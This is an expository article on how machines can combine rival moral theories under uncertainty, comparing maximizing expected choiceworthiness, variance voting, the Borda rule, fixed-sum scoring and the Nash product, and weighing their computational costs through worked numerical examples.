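# Simplified moral-uncertainty aggregation for machines with limited computing power: what is lost and how to judge it

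## What the machine has to compute, and what it costs

Moral uncertainty means not knowing which moral theory is correct. A person who knows all the relevant facts, including exactly what each of her choices would bring about, may still not know which one she ought to make. This is a problem for machine ethics, the field that tries to build moral standards into computer systems, because a program needs an explicit procedure before it can choose anything, and moral philosophers have not agreed on a theory to write into it.

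*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) begins with Alice, who has £20. She can eat out at a pleasant restaurant or pay for four insecticide-treated bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She knows these facts but not how strong her obligations to distant strangers are, so she does not know whether eating out is morally permissible. Governments face the same difficulty with a carbon tax. Even if ministers could forecast every effect, they would still have to weigh the people alive now, whom the tax makes poorer, against people in the future, whom it benefits on balance.

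Suppose Alice hands her decision to a budgeting program. The program needs a menu, the set of options it compares in one decision. MacAskill and colleagues assume that the options exclude one another and together cover everything Alice could do; an option can be a single act or a whole plan. The program also needs a list of moral theories. These can be complete theories, such as a particular form of utilitarianism (the family of views on which the right act is the one that produces the most welfare), or single disputed considerations, such as whether killing is equivalent to letting die. Each theory has a credence, the probability that it is correct, and the credences sum to one. Each theory also gives every option a degree of choiceworthiness, the strength of the reasons for choosing it, which may be a number or only a place in a ranking. *Accounting for Context* (2026), a paper on how circumstances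 should shape a machine's credences, uses the same inputs.

The best-known way to combine them is maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC): choose the option with the highest credence-weighted sum of choiceworthiness. Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus (2021), in *Computer Says I Don't Know*, write the rule out for AI systems. In their notation, slightly simplified, the overall choiceworthiness of an action *a* is

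W(a) = C(1)·W₁(a) + C(2)·W₂(a) + … + C(n)·Wₙ(a)

where C(t) is the credence in theory *t* and Wₜ(a) is the choiceworthiness of the action under that theory.

To illustrate the rule with invented numbers, suppose Alice's program has two moral views. Strangers count in full on the demanding view, but Alice may discount them heavily on the partial view. The restaurant dinner is worth 4 points on both views, while each net is worth 6 points on the demanding view and half a point on the partial one. A third option is a cheaper dinner, worth 2 points to Alice, plus two nets bought with the money saved.

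| Option | Demanding view (credence 0.3) | Partial view (credence 0.7) | Weighted sum | Weighted sum with the partial view's scores times 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant dinner | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 15.2 |
| Cheaper dinner and two nets | 14 | 3 | 6.3 | 14.7 |
| Four nets | 24 | 2 | 8.6 | 14.2 |

MEC selects the four nets, although the program assigns the partial view more than twice as much credence as the demanding view. The stakes are far higher on the demanding view, so any credence in it above one in eleven is enough for MEC to select the nets. The last column is there because of a difficulty with the numbers themselves.

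### What kind of numbers the theories supply

Some moral theories only rank options. A code of duties in strict order of priority, for example, might put keeping a promise before helping a stranger, and helping a stranger before being polite. Under this code, breaking a promise is worse than being rude, but the code doesn't specify how much worse. Its choiceworthiness is therefore ordinal, and MacAskill and colleagues allow any strictly increasing transformation of an ordinal theory's numbers to represent the same theory. A programmer could label three options 3, 2 and 1, or 100, 2 and 1, but the MEC formula's answer would depend on which labels the programmer chose. Other theories treat some values as incomparable and leave some pairs of options unranked, so no assignment of numbers can represent them.

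On an interval scale, the ratios of differences between scores are meaningful. For example, the step from 10 to 30 degrees Celsius is twice the step from 10 to 20, and it is still twice as large in Fahrenheit, which has a different zero and a different degree size. The demanding view uses this kind of scale. Moving from the restaurant dinner to four nets gains 20 points, twice the gain from moving to the cheaper dinner with two nets. If we multiply all the view's scores by a positive constant and add another constant, this ratio stays the same, so the new scores represent the same theory equally well. The multiplier can change how MEC ranks the options, but the added constant can't, because it changes every option's weighted sum by the same amount.

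The last column of the table multiplies the partial view's scores by 5. The dinner is still best on that view, and the ratios of the differences between its scores are the same, but the program now chooses the dinner instead of the nets. To prevent this, the program needs a common scale, a unit in which it can compare differences in choiceworthiness between theories. In Alice's case, the dinner can serve as the unit because its worth to her is the same on both views, which differ only about strangers.

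Theories seldom overlap so conveniently. The forum post *Making decisions under moral uncertainty* gives an example from a thesis by the philosopher Christian Tarsney. Hedonistic utilitarianism and preference utilitarianism agree about everything except what has value in itself, which for the hedonist is only pleasure and the absence of pain. Even for theories this similar, it is hard to see what would fix the exchange rate between a unit of pleasure and a unit of satisfied preference. There may be no such rate between utilitarianism and a code of ranked duties.

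For this reason MacAskill and colleagues use MEC as their default but depart from it where the expectation is not well defined. They sort decisions by how much information the theories provide, within each theory and across theories, and consider the right rule for each combination separately. Martinho and colleagues likewise acknowledge that their formula is a restricted version of a framework with further provisions for different types of theory.

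### Machines that are unsure, and whose views they weigh

Kyle Bogosian brought this framework to machine ethics in 2017, in *Implementation of Moral Uncertainty in Intelligent Machines*, where he proposed that designers build machines to be fundamentally uncertain about morality. According to *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023), he saw two problems in moral disagreement. The first is that engineers, policymakers and philosophers who disagree about ethics find it hard to cooperate on a design. The second is that when opinion is divided among many theories, a machine that follows only one is statistically unlikely to be following the right one.

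Boddington, Millican and Wooldridge, in their *Editor's Introduction* to the journal issue that carried the paper, say his remedy was MacAskill's voting procedure, in which the theories are the voters and credences help to set the weight of their votes. Voting only partly overcomes the objection that moral theories are incommensurable, although Martinho and colleagues credit it with overcoming that objection. A vote can do without a common scale because it either ignores the sizes of the theories' differences or rescales them by some convention, and either way the designer makes a choice that the theories don't settle.

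Boddington and colleagues question the approach because it appears to assume that a correct moral theory exists and that each theory proposed so far has some probability of being it, which many moral theorists would contest. They also suspect that a method built on weights and sums suits people who lean towards consequentialism (judging acts by their results) better than people with absolute prohibitions. There is also a regress, because people who disagree about theories will disagree about how much credence to give each one. They report Bogosian's reply that some errors are unavoidable and that there is no alternative, but they think keeping a human in the loop is one. That works well enough for Alice's £20, although it returns the question to a person who was already unsure. It does not work for a vehicle that has half a second to brake.

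The weights given to moral theories are easily confused with the shares of people who hold them. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, distinguish value aggregation, uncertainty aggregation and social aggregation. Social aggregation combines the preferences or judgments of different people, and it dominates current work on aligning AI systems with human values. Combining moral theories is a different task, although both can use the same weighted sum. A credence of 0.7 in the partial view means that it is probably true, while a share of 0.7 means that seven people in ten hold it. Even if everyone in a country agreed on one theory, that theory could still be wrong.

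For practical reasons, Martinho and colleagues explicitly redefine the credence in a theory as the share of the population that adheres to it, so that they can estimate it from the choices people make in experiments. The Moral Machine experiment, an online survey of dilemmas for self-driving cars, gathered the preferences of 1.3 million respondents, and a system that consults every preference separately may be too slow for a split-second decision. Averaging everyone into one profile is fast but can erase minority views. So they fit a statistical model that sorts people into a few classes, each with its own moral preferences, and the machine weighs the classes. This is a sensible way to represent a society. But using it to decide which theory is true requires the extra premise that more popular theories are more likely to be true, which the model does not establish.

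Baum and Slavkovik argue more broadly that polling people cannot replace moral aggregation. Someone still has to decide who has standing, how to elicit and measure the judgments, and which procedure combines them. These are moral choices, and a learned model can hide them. Below, the weights are credences in theories unless stated otherwise.

### Where the computing time goes

The weighted sum takes little computation, so it is unlikely to be the step that makes MEC too demanding for a machine. With *n* theories and *k* options, the program performs *n* × *k* multiplications, slightly fewer additions, and a single pass to find the largest total. Alice's table takes six multiplications. Five theories and a thousand options take 5,000, which a processor that does a billion multiplications a second finishes in five millionths of a second.

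Filling in the table can be much harder than computing the sum. Baum and Slavkovik divide a machine's moral decision into three stages: evaluation, which identifies the morally relevant factors and weighs each option by them; assessment, which sorts the options into permissible and impermissible; and decision, which selects an option and carries it out. Their example is a content-moderation system that must decide whether to remove the wartime photograph known as "Napalm Girl". The picture shows a naked child, documents the horrors of war, has historical importance, belongs to the public domain, and portrays a private individual who is still alive. How much each of these matters depends on the platform and its audience. The sum is trivial because there are only two options, so nearly all the work lies in recognising what is in the picture and what it means under each theory.

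Uncertainty about consequences multiplies that work. If each option could lead to any of 100 outcomes, a thousand options and five theories require 500,000 separate scores. If each score takes a tenth of a second, computing them all takes about 14 hours, while the sum at the end takes a few millionths of a second. The program also cannot always reuse one forecast for every theory, because the scores depend on different facts. A utilitarian score requires a forecast of everyone's welfare, while a score for respect of rights depends on who consented to what.

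The amount of computation also depends on the number of options, which is often the number of possible plans. Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, define the space of plans as every sequence of a given length that an agent can form from a finite set of actions. With 4 possible actions at each of 20 steps, there are 4²⁰ sequences, or about 1.1 trillion. A program that scored a million of them a second under one theory would need nearly 13 days. With 30 steps, it would need about 36,500 years. These plans are fixed in advance, and there are many more if the program can adjust to what it observes. If it might see either of two things after each action, a plan of only five steps has 4³¹ versions, or about 4.6 billion billion.

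In *On the computational complexity of ethics*, Stenseke (2024) asks how general this problem is. Computational complexity theory classifies problems by how the time or memory a computer needs grows with the size of the input, regardless of the speed of any particular machine. Stenseke introduces the idea with a salad bar. Someone who judges each ingredient separately only has to consider each one once. But sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple are delicious separately and terrible together, so finding the best salad means tasting combinations. With 30 ingredients there are 1,073,741,823 combinations, which would take roughly 34 years to taste at one per second. (Stenseke adds that 60 ingredients would take 37 billion years at a billion combinations per second. His own formula gives about 37 years, but the error doesn't undermine his argument.) Moral choices interact in the same way. For example,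 two aid projects may each do good alone but undermine each other when an agency runs both.

Choosing the best salad is NP-hard. This means it is at least as hard as every problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly, and most computer scientists believe that no method solves NP-hard problems quickly in all cases. Stenseke then finds tractability problems in consequentialism, deontology (ethics based on duties and rules) and virtue ethics (ethics based on character). For consequentialism, they come from the number of possible plans, from inference about causes, and from changing environments that an agent sees only in part. For deontology, applying general rules raises difficulties of logic, meaning and strategic interaction. For virtue ethics, the difficulty is the computation that learning requires. Some of the problems are undecidable, meaning no algorithm can solve them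 in every case, however long it runs. He concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible.

These results concern finding the best answer in the worst case. They do not show how often a delivery robot or a budgeting program would face anything close to that case, and Stenseke himself points out that heuristics, prior knowledge and learning can yield answers that are good enough. He also analyses the moral theories one at a time and does not address uncertainty between them. But MEC needs scores from every theory on the list, so a program that computes them exactly has to do the work for each theory, including the one that requires the most computation.

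Extra theories add almost no computation if every theory scores a plan by adding up scores for its separate steps and all the scores lie on a common scale. The program can then merge the theories before it plans. It computes one credence-weighted score for each step and looks for the plan with the highest total, as it would for a single theory. Standard planning methods can then often avoid listing the trillion sequences, because they reuse the best continuation from each situation. Merging fails for theories that only rank options and for theories that judge a plan as a whole, as when a lie at step 3 makes every later step that depends on it worse. In those cases the program has to keep several assessments of each partial plan, and it cannot discard a partial plan merely because it does poorly under one theory.

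*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) deals with planning under several moral theories at once. It models the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to new situations with known probabilities, and solves it with a heuristic search adapted from methods for problems with several objectives. Instead of MEC, it uses a rule from the philosopher Sven-Ove Hansson, in which the agent imagines looking back on its decision from each possible outcome. The paper tests the method on one dilemma, whether to steal insulin for someone who needs it. This shows that the method runs, but not how well it handles a large number of options.

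Kanwal and colleagues supply the clearest account of what an agent gives up when its budget is too small. They describe a moral problem by its breadth and its depth. Breadth is the number of affected parties that the agent represents plus the number of links through which the treatment of one party affects another. Depth is how many steps ahead it traces the consequences. In their simplified cost model, an agent with breadth *b* and depth *H* pays

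Cost = αb + βbHᵖ

where α and β are positive constants and *p* is at least 1. With a fixed and reasonably large budget, the greatest affordable depth shrinks in proportion to b^(−1/p). If *p* is 1, an agent that doubles the breadth of its concern has to halve how far ahead it looks. If *p* is 2, it loses about 29 per cent of its foresight. The model is an optimistic one, because it leaves out the worst-case search over action sequences, where the trillion plans came from.

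They also work through an example in which a moderator of a small online network can sanction either two extremists or the extremists and a user who connects them to two moderates. The score penalises polarization, so all values are negative, and higher is better. A planner that looks two steps ahead chooses the wider sanction, which scores −0.088 against −0.297 for the narrow one. A planner that looks ten steps ahead accounts for the resentment that builds up and chooses the narrow sanction, which scores −0.581 against −0.715. Over an unlimited horizon the narrow sanction is better, and the short-sighted planner's choice scores about 0.32 lower. A planner with unlimited foresight makes the same mistake if it saves computation by grouping the extremists with the connector, because it must then treat all three alike and cannot sanction only the extremists.

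Kanwal and colleagues call this shortfall regret. The full rule is the aggregation rule a designer takes as the standard, and a simplified rule is a procedure meant to replace it that needs less computation. The corresponding measure for moral uncertainty is the loss, which is the full rule's score for its own choice minus its score for the simplified rule's choice. If Alice's program used only the partial view, it would book the restaurant. Measured by MEC on the original scores, the loss would be 8.6 minus 4.0, or 4.6 points.

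*Bounded Morality* measures regret against a single moral objective, which it assumes is already known. It treats utilitarianism, contractualism and other moral theories as reasoning strategies suited to different budgets, whereas most philosophers see them as rival accounts of what is right. If the theories were only strategies, a credence in utilitarianism could not be the probability that it is true, and MEC would have nothing to average. A designer can still use the paper's accounting of costs without accepting this view of the theories.

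Combining the theories can also take a lot of computation. MEC needs little once it has the scores, but Kemeny's rule, a method for combining rankings, can need much more. It finds the overall ranking that disagrees as little as possible with the individual ones, counting disagreements pair by pair. Ten options have 3,628,800 possible orderings, which a computer handles easily, but twenty have about 2.4 billion billion. Some methods avoid checking every ordering, but the problem is NP-hard, so a designer who chose Kemeny's rule because the theories supply only rankings could find that combining those rankings has become the bottleneck.

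### Three sources of loss and four kinds of shortcut

A machine can fall short of an ideal combination of moral theories for three reasons, and designers need to tell them apart because the remedies differ. The first is impossibility. Arrow's theorem, a result from the study of voting, shows that no rule for combining rankings can have all of a small set of modest properties, and better hardware can't change that. The second is missing information. The theories may only rank the options, or may lack a common scale, as when the multiplier of 5 flipped Alice's decision. More computing power doesn't help here either, but further moral argument might. So might a convention, such as giving theories equal say, so that a theory's influence depends on its credence and not on the size of its numbers. The third reason is limited computation, which causes the only losses that a faster processor or a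 better algorithm can recover.

Shortcuts belong to the last category, at least by intention. Each one reduces the work of filling in the table of scores in a different way. A designer can consult fewer theories, which removes whole columns and saves the most when a dropped theory needs a lot of computation. The machine can compare fewer options, which removes rows and is the only shortcut that directly reduces the trillion plans. It can also keep the whole table but fill it with rougher scores, such as rankings or coarse grades, that take less computation. Or a designer can do the work in advance, by training a system on many past or simulated decisions until it produces a choice without building the table at all. Any of these can also bring back one of the other two kinds of loss. For example, a program that replaces precise scores with rankings to save time discards information that its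 theories supplied, and Arrow's theorem then applies to it, though it did not apply to the full rule.

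## Setting the full standard: which rule, and what equal say means

The loss in Alice's case depends on which rule the designer treats as the full rule. Under MEC, the shortcut of using only the partial view loses 4.6 points. But suppose the two views have no common scale, and the designer rescales each view's scores to the same spread before weighting them. The demanding view's 4, 14 and 24 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and the partial view's 4, 3 and 2 become 1.22, 0 and −1.22. The dinner now wins with a weighted sum of 0.49, against −0.49 for the four nets, so the same shortcut loses nothing. A designer therefore has to choose the full rule before testing any shortcut against it.

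MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord settle on three rules, one for each kind of information.

| What the theories supply | Rule |
|---|---|
| Scores on a common scale | MEC: take the credence-weighted sum of the scores as they stand |
| Interval-scale scores without a common scale | Variance voting: rescale each theory's scores to the same variance, then take the credence-weighted sum |
| Rankings only | Borda rule: score each option by the number it beats minus the number that beat it, then take the credence-weighted sum |

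All three rules end in the same weighted sum and differ only in the numbers that go into it.

### Why MEC comes first

MacAskill (2014), in *Normative Uncertainty*, describes a doctor, Susan, who has one vial of a drug and three patients with the same illness: a man and two chimpanzees. She thinks it equally likely that the chimpanzees' welfare has no moral value and that it matters as much as a human's. Curing the man is worth 100 on either view. Curing both chimpanzees is worth nothing on the first view and 200 on the second. If she splits the vial, the man recovers almost completely and each chimpanzee recovers halfway, which is worth 99 on the first view and 199 on the second. The expected values are 100 for curing the man alone, 100 for curing the chimpanzees alone and 149 for splitting. Neither view ranks splitting first, so Susan would never choose it if she acted on only one of them.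 But compared with splitting, each of the other choices gains at most one point and risks a serious wrong.

People already reason this way about facts. Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, points out that we use the same decision theory for the weather and for elections, and that we wear seat belts although we will probably not crash. MEC treats moral questions the same way. It is stakes-sensitive, meaning that it gives a theory more weight when more is at stake by that theory's own scores.

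Makins also shows the drawback of this. His example is a lottery winner with a credence of 0.4 in an impartial view and 0.6 in a view that favours family. The impartial view assigns a value of 1,000 to giving the money to a malaria charity and 10 to giving it to family, while the family view assigns 40 and 60. MEC scores the charity at 424 and the family at 40. With these values, the charity would win at any credence in the impartial view above about 2 per cent. Philosophers use the term swamping when a theory the agent thinks is almost certainly false settles the decision because it assigns such different values to the options. Swamping and stakes sensitivity are the same property, so a designer cannot remove one entirely and keep the other.

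Brian Hedden's example, which MacAskill and colleagues discuss, is more extreme. It involves a policy that would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halve average happiness. Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's happiness, and average utilitarianism ranks them by the mean. If a unit of total happiness counts the same as a unit of average happiness, MEC recommends the policy unless the agent is more than 99.99999999 per cent confident in the average view. One can accept this result, treat it as an objection to MEC, or conclude that the two units were never comparable, which leads to variance voting.

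Makins would score each option by how much the agent would desire it on the supposition that a given theory is true, rather than by how much value the theory assigns to it. All the scores then measure one agent's desires, which gives them a common scale. For a machine, though, the designer has to decide whose desires to use. If that person cares little about morality, her scores for different options would differ only slightly, even under a theory she thinks very likely to be true.

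### Equal say and the equal-range rule

Prioritarianism, a close relative of utilitarianism, gives benefits to the worse off more weight than equal benefits to the better off. Both theories agree that saving two people with identical lives is twice as good as saving one. MacAskill and colleagues show that setting the value of saving one such person as equal on both theories doesn't produce a common scale, because the exchange rate changes with the person's age. Suppose a drug gives nine more years to someone who has lived 16, and the prioritarian values a life at the square root of the years lived. The gain is 9 for the utilitarian and √25 − √16 = 1 for the prioritarian, so one prioritarian unit equals nine utilitarian ones. For someone who has lived 64 years, the prioritarian gain is √73 − √64, or about 0.54, so one prioritarian unit equals about 16.5 utilitarian ones.

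A designer could pick a rate, but the choice may settle most later decisions. If total and average utilitarianism count equally in a world with one inhabitant, the total view determines almost every decision about population in a world of billions. If they count equally in a world of 10¹⁰⁰ people, the average view determines almost all of those decisions. MacAskill and colleagues want a rule that doesn't favour either theory in this way, so they require equal say, which means that a theory's influence depends only on the credence it is given.

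Ted Lockhart proposed a rule of this kind in 2000, under the name Principle of Equity among Moral Theories. It treats each theory's best option in a situation as equally good and each theory's worst as equally bad, so every theory's scores have the same range. Suppose two theories have equal credence, and one scores three options 10, 9 and 0 while the other scores them 0, 90 and 100. On the raw numbers, the third option wins narrowly, with an average of 50 against 49.5 for the second. Lockhart's rule divides the second theory's scores by ten, and the second option then wins with 9 against 5 for each of the others. This seems right, because the second option is nearly as good as the best one on both theories.

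Andrew Sepielli's most telling objection is that the rule is arbitrary. He asks why it should equalize the best and worst scores rather than the distance from the best score to the mean, or from the mean to the worst. Amartya Sen had similarly objected to an analogous rule for combining people's preferences. He noted that setting each person's worst option at 0 and the sum of all her scores at 1 is just as symmetrical as setting the worst at 0 and the best at 1.

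Lockhart defended his rule as fair competition among theories, like counting every citizen's vote equally. Sepielli replied that theories, unlike people, can't be treated unfairly, and that if a theory implies that little is at stake, we should represent it that way. MacAskill and colleagues accept this where the theories are comparable. Where the theories aren't comparable, they argue, there is no fact about which one has more at stake, so nothing is misrepresented, and equal say is meant to keep the decision procedure neutral about which theory is true. They answer the charge of arbitrariness by arguing that equal say, once made precise, singles out one rule, which is different from Lockhart's.

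The equal-range rule fails because it uses only the two extreme scores. MacAskill and colleagues give an example in which the range covers every decision an agent could face. Sophie has 1 per cent credence in an absolutist view on which nearly every act is either permissible or terribly wrong. The rest of her credence is in a form of utilitarianism whose best possible outcome is saving 10 billion lives and whose worst is forcing 10 billion people to live in agony. A murderer is at her door, and a lie would save her family. Under equal ranges, lying is as bad on the absolutist view as the 10 billion lives of agony are on the utilitarian one. Sophie therefore may not lie, even if her credence in absolutism is only one in a hundred million, because that fraction of 10 billion is still 100 lives. The rule gives far more influence to a theory that puts almost every option at one extreme or the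 other than to one that puts most options near the middle.

### Variance voting and the running example

Variance is the average squared distance of a theory's scores from their mean, and its square root is the standard deviation. Variance voting subtracts the theory's mean from each score and divides by its standard deviation, so that every theory ends with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1:

V(a) = Σ C(t) · (Wₜ(a) − mₜ) / sₜ

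Here mₜ and sₜ are the mean and standard deviation of theory *t*'s scores over the menu, and the sum runs over all the theories. If a theory scores every option the same, its standard deviation is zero, so the program leaves its scores as they are and the theory doesn't affect the choice.

Suppose a machine must choose among four options using three moral theories that lack a common scale. T1 has a credence of 0.5, strongly favours A and B, and gives scores of up to 10. T2 has a credence of 0.3 and counts only against A. T3 has a credence of 0.2 and favours only C.

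| Option | T1 raw | T2 raw | T3 raw | Weighted sum of raw scores | T1 rescaled | T2 rescaled | T3 rescaled | Variance voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 5.0 | 1.10 | −1.73 | −0.58 | −0.08 |
| B | 9 | 1 | 0 | 4.8 | 0.88 | 0.58 | −0.58 | 0.50 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −1.10 | 0.58 | 1.73 | −0.03 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | −0.88 | 0.58 | −0.58 | −0.38 |

The raw sum picks A because T1 uses a longer scale. Variance voting picks B whatever units the theories use. B is nearly the best option under T1 and avoids A's low score under T2. Below, variance voting is the full rule for this example, so a shortcut that chose A would have a loss of 0.50 − (−0.08) = 0.58.

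T2 singles out one option as bad, and T3 singles out one as good. After rescaling, that option is 2.31 points from the rest under both. If the rule had equalized the distance from the best score to the mean, T2's gap would have been three times T3's. If it had equalized the distance from the mean to the worst score, T3's gap would have been three times T2's.

MacAskill and colleagues give two more general arguments for equal variance, one of which is geometric. A theory that scores every option the same has no say, so a theory's distance from the nearest such theory can measure its say. With two options, A and B, each theory is a point whose coordinates are its scores for A and B, and the theories with no say lie along the diagonal where the two scores are equal. Theories at (−4, 1), (3, 4) and (4, 1) are about 3.5, 0.7 and 2.1 units from it. With any number of options, the nearest theory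 with no say gives every option the original theory's mean score. The distance to it is the standard deviation of the original theory's scores multiplied by the square root of the number of options. That square root is the same for every theory on a given menu, so equal distances mean equal variances.

This argument assumes straight-line distance, so Sepielli's question now applies to the choice of distance measure. One could instead measure distance by the largest change that any single score needs. The distance from a theory to the nearest one without a say would then be half the range of its scores, and the same reasoning would support Lockhart's rule.

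The other argument, which MacAskill and colleagues find more compelling, adapts the idea of voting power, the chance that one vote decides an election. Suppose we don't yet know how credence will be divided among the possible theories, and we raise the credence of one theory very slightly. Sometimes this changes which option wins, and the new winner is better by that theory's scores. Theories have equal say if the expected improvement is the same whichever theory gets the extra credence. Comparing the improvements requires a common scale, which should be the one the rule uses to make decisions. MacAskill and colleagues cite a proof by Owen Cotton-Barratt that only equal variance meets both conditions. Because the equal-variance rule follows from two different definitions of equal say, the charge that it is arbitrary is much weaker, although someone who rejects both definitions can still reject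 the rule.

If every option counts once, a theory's influence can depend on how the options are divided. In one of their examples, two theories both have a variance of 54 over four options. Splitting one option into two morally identical ones, such as flicking a switch to the left or to the right, raises the variances to 59.2 and 66.2, and the second theory loses influence for no moral reason. Their remedy is to give each option a size, called its measure, and to weight the variance by it. The two ways of flicking the switch then share the measure of the original option, and both variances stay at 54. Someone has to set the measures, and a route planner that generates hundreds of nearly identical routes would need a way to detect the similarity.

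### Two options and the loss of stakes

With two options, variance voting favors the option preferred by theories with more total credence. Suppose a theory scores the options *x* and *y*, with *x* larger. The mean is halfway between them, so each score is (*x* − *y*)/2 away from it, which is also the standard deviation. The rescaled scores are therefore always +1 and −1. An option's total is the credence of the theories that prefer it minus the credence of those that prefer the other one. Theories that are indifferent add nothing to either total.

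If Alice can choose only between the restaurant and four nets, the partial view's 0.7 outweighs the demanding view's 0.3, even if the same money would save eight million children instead of protecting eight. Equalizing within the menu causes this, and Lockhart's rule has the same effect when applied within the menu, because it turns every pair of scores into 1 and 0.

MacAskill and colleagues reply that theories without a common scale have no shared measure of which has more at stake. This reply addresses comparisons between the demanding view and the partial view, but not comparisons between two decisions under the demanding view alone. The demanding view has an interval scale, so it implies that the second decision matters a million times more than the first. The machine could use this information without knowing any exchange rate between theories.

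Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, average each theory's variance over all the situations their agent encounters. Suppose an agent faces two kinds of two-option decision equally often, and a theory's scores differ by 2 points in one and by 10 in the other. The average variance is 13, and dividing by its square root, about 3.6, turns the theory's scores into ±0.28 in the minor decision and ±1.39 in the major one. Each theory then has the same influence overall, but more of it in decisions where its scores differ more. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer to equalize variance across only the options in the current decision, partly because a decision-maker can list those options but not every possible one.

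If no common scale exists, variance voting discards nothing, but if one exists and we haven't found it, variance voting can hide a real difference in stakes. For the second case, Ecoffet and Lehman suggest a research programme in which human experts either supply the scores directly or judge what to do in many situations, and the designers infer a scale from their answers. A designer who thinks this could work should use variance voting only until such a scale is available.

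### Splitting a theory in two

Equal say also limits how a rule may use credence. Ecoffet and Lehman, who call the requirement proportional say, show this with the trolley problem. A runaway trolley will hit several people unless the agent diverts it onto a track where it will hit one. The agent has a credence of 0.4 in deontology, which forbids diverting the trolley, and 0.6 in utilitarianism, which requires it. Suppose each theory receives a budget equal to its credence and n votes cost n², so that each theory gets votes equal to the square root of its budget. Deontology gets √0.4, or about 0.63 votes, utilitarianism gets √0.6, or about 0.77, and the agent diverts the trolley.

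Now suppose a philosopher points out that there are two versions of deontology, and the designer gives each a credence of 0.2. Both still forbid diverting the trolley. Each gets √0.2, or about 0.45 votes, for a total of about 0.89, which beats utilitarianism's 0.77. The agent therefore lets the trolley run on, even though the designer's total credence in deontology is still 0.4.

The square root causes this, because two small budgets yield more votes than one large budget of the same total size. Ecoffet and Lehman avoid the problem by giving every theory the same budget and multiplying its votes by its credence afterwards, so two versions with credence 0.2 each have the same total weight as one theory with credence 0.4. MEC and variance voting also avoid it, since both multiply scores by credence. This holds only when the versions score the options alike. If the two versions of deontology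 disagree about some option on the menu, splitting them adds new information to variance voting, and the result may reasonably change.

### Lists that mix different kinds of theory

A real machine may have some theories that share a common scale, some with their own interval scales, and some that only rank options. MacAskill and colleagues reject the natural stepwise procedure, which combines the comparable theories by MEC, then adds the other interval theories by variance voting, and finally adds the rankings by the Borda rule. They reject it because of cases like the following one.

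Suppose an agent has a credence of 4/9 in a theory that ranks A above B and B above C but doesn't score them. Two other theories score the options on a common scale. One has a credence of 2/9 and gives A, B and C scores of 20, 10 and 0, and the other has a credence of 3/9 and gives them 0, 10 and 20. MEC combines these two theories' scores into 8, 10 and 12, a slight preference for C. But the last step uses only the resulting ranking, with a credence of 5/9 behind it, so C wins. If the agent then rules out the theory that scores A at 20, the remaining theories have credences of 4/7 and 3/7, and A wins. The agent has switched to A because it ruled out a theory that favoured A.

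They very tentatively recommend a single step instead. The program computes Borda scores for the theories that only rank, rescales them to the same variance as the interval theories' scores, and takes one weighted sum over all the theories. Theories that share a common scale are rescaled jointly, which preserves the differences between them. In the example, A wins both before and after the change of credence, because the two comparable theories now largely cancel each other in the sum.

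Christian Tarsney found that uncertainty about facts can bring the problem back. Suppose a theory scores the options 20, 10 and 0 under one state of the world and 0, 10 and 20 under another, and the two states are almost equally likely. If the program averages over the facts first and rescales afterwards, it again turns a slight preference into a full-strength vote. MacAskill and colleagues mostly assume that the facts are known, but a machine can rarely do so. They favour taking a single expectation over facts and theories together. However, the program then averages over outcomes for every theory, which overrides any theory's own rule for handling risk, such as always avoiding the worst possible outcome.

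### Fixed sums and products

In *Fixed-Sum Choiceworthiness Distribution in Maximizing Expected Choiceworthiness*, Leicht (2023) proposes that every theory distribute the same total choiceworthiness across the menu. The program divides each of a theory's scores by their sum and multiplies the result by the fixed total. No score may be negative. The method resembles cumulative voting, in which each voter has a set number of votes to spread over the candidates. For Leicht, equal say means an equal number of votes. In the running example, with a total of 1, B wins with 0.325, ahead of C (0.300), A (0.250) and D (0.125).

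Fixed-sum scoring remains sensitive to stakes when there are only two options. Leicht compares a world of a trillion people at 100 units of well-being each with a world of a hundred people at 101. Total utilitarianism gives almost its whole allotment to the larger world, while average utilitarianism divides its allotment almost evenly. The larger world is therefore chosen even if the total view has only about half a per cent of the credence. Under variance voting, the total view would need more than half. The fixed sum also limits swamping, since no theory can give an option more than its entire allotment. Leicht concedes that theories with enormous stakes may get too little weight as a result. He suggests that an agent could give such theories more credence in large-scale decisions, but the probability of a theory doesn't depend on the size of the decision.

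The method's main weakness is that it needs a meaningful zero. Adding 1 to each of T1's scores turns 10, 9, 0 and 1 into 11, 10, 1 and 2. On an interval scale this represents the same theory, and variance voting gives the same answer. Under fixed-sum scoring, however, C now beats B by 0.321 to 0.308. Leicht replies that purely interval theories are rare, because most theories that use numbers also include some information about zero points or ratios. He adds that when a theory has no natural zero, the choice of one can express the theory's stakes. That suits a philosopher describing a theory, but in a machine the programmer chooses the zero, and in this example that choice decides the outcome.

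MacAskill and colleagues object to rules of this kind because they favour theories that single out one option as good. Suppose one theory gives four options 1, 1, 1 and 97 points, and another gives them 33, 32, 32 and 3. Both distribute 100 points, but the first gives its favourite a much larger advantage. Leicht answers that the second theory may have more influence when the agent wants a full ranking, or when some outside reason eliminates the top option. He also thinks a theory that strongly favours one option should have more say in choosing a single option than a theory that mildly approves of three. The first answer is little help to a machine that has to act on a single option. The second reflects a disagreement about what equal say means, namely whether approval of a single option should count for more than, less than or the same as condemnation of one.

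Whereas MEC adds, the Nash product raises each theory's score for an option to the power of the theory's credence and multiplies the results. It then chooses the option with the largest product. One very low score lowers the product sharply, so the rule favours compromises. In the running example, every option scores 0 under at least one theory, so all four products are 0. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) avoid this in *Intuitions of Compromise* by allowing only scores of 1 or more. If we add 1 to every score in the example, B wins with 3.89, against 3.32 for A, 1.74 for D and 1.41 for C.

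Multiplying all of a theory's scores by the same number does not change which product is largest, so the Nash product does not need a common unit. It does need a zero point, as fixed-sum scoring does. If T1's scores ran from 30 to 40 instead of from 1 to 11, C would win.

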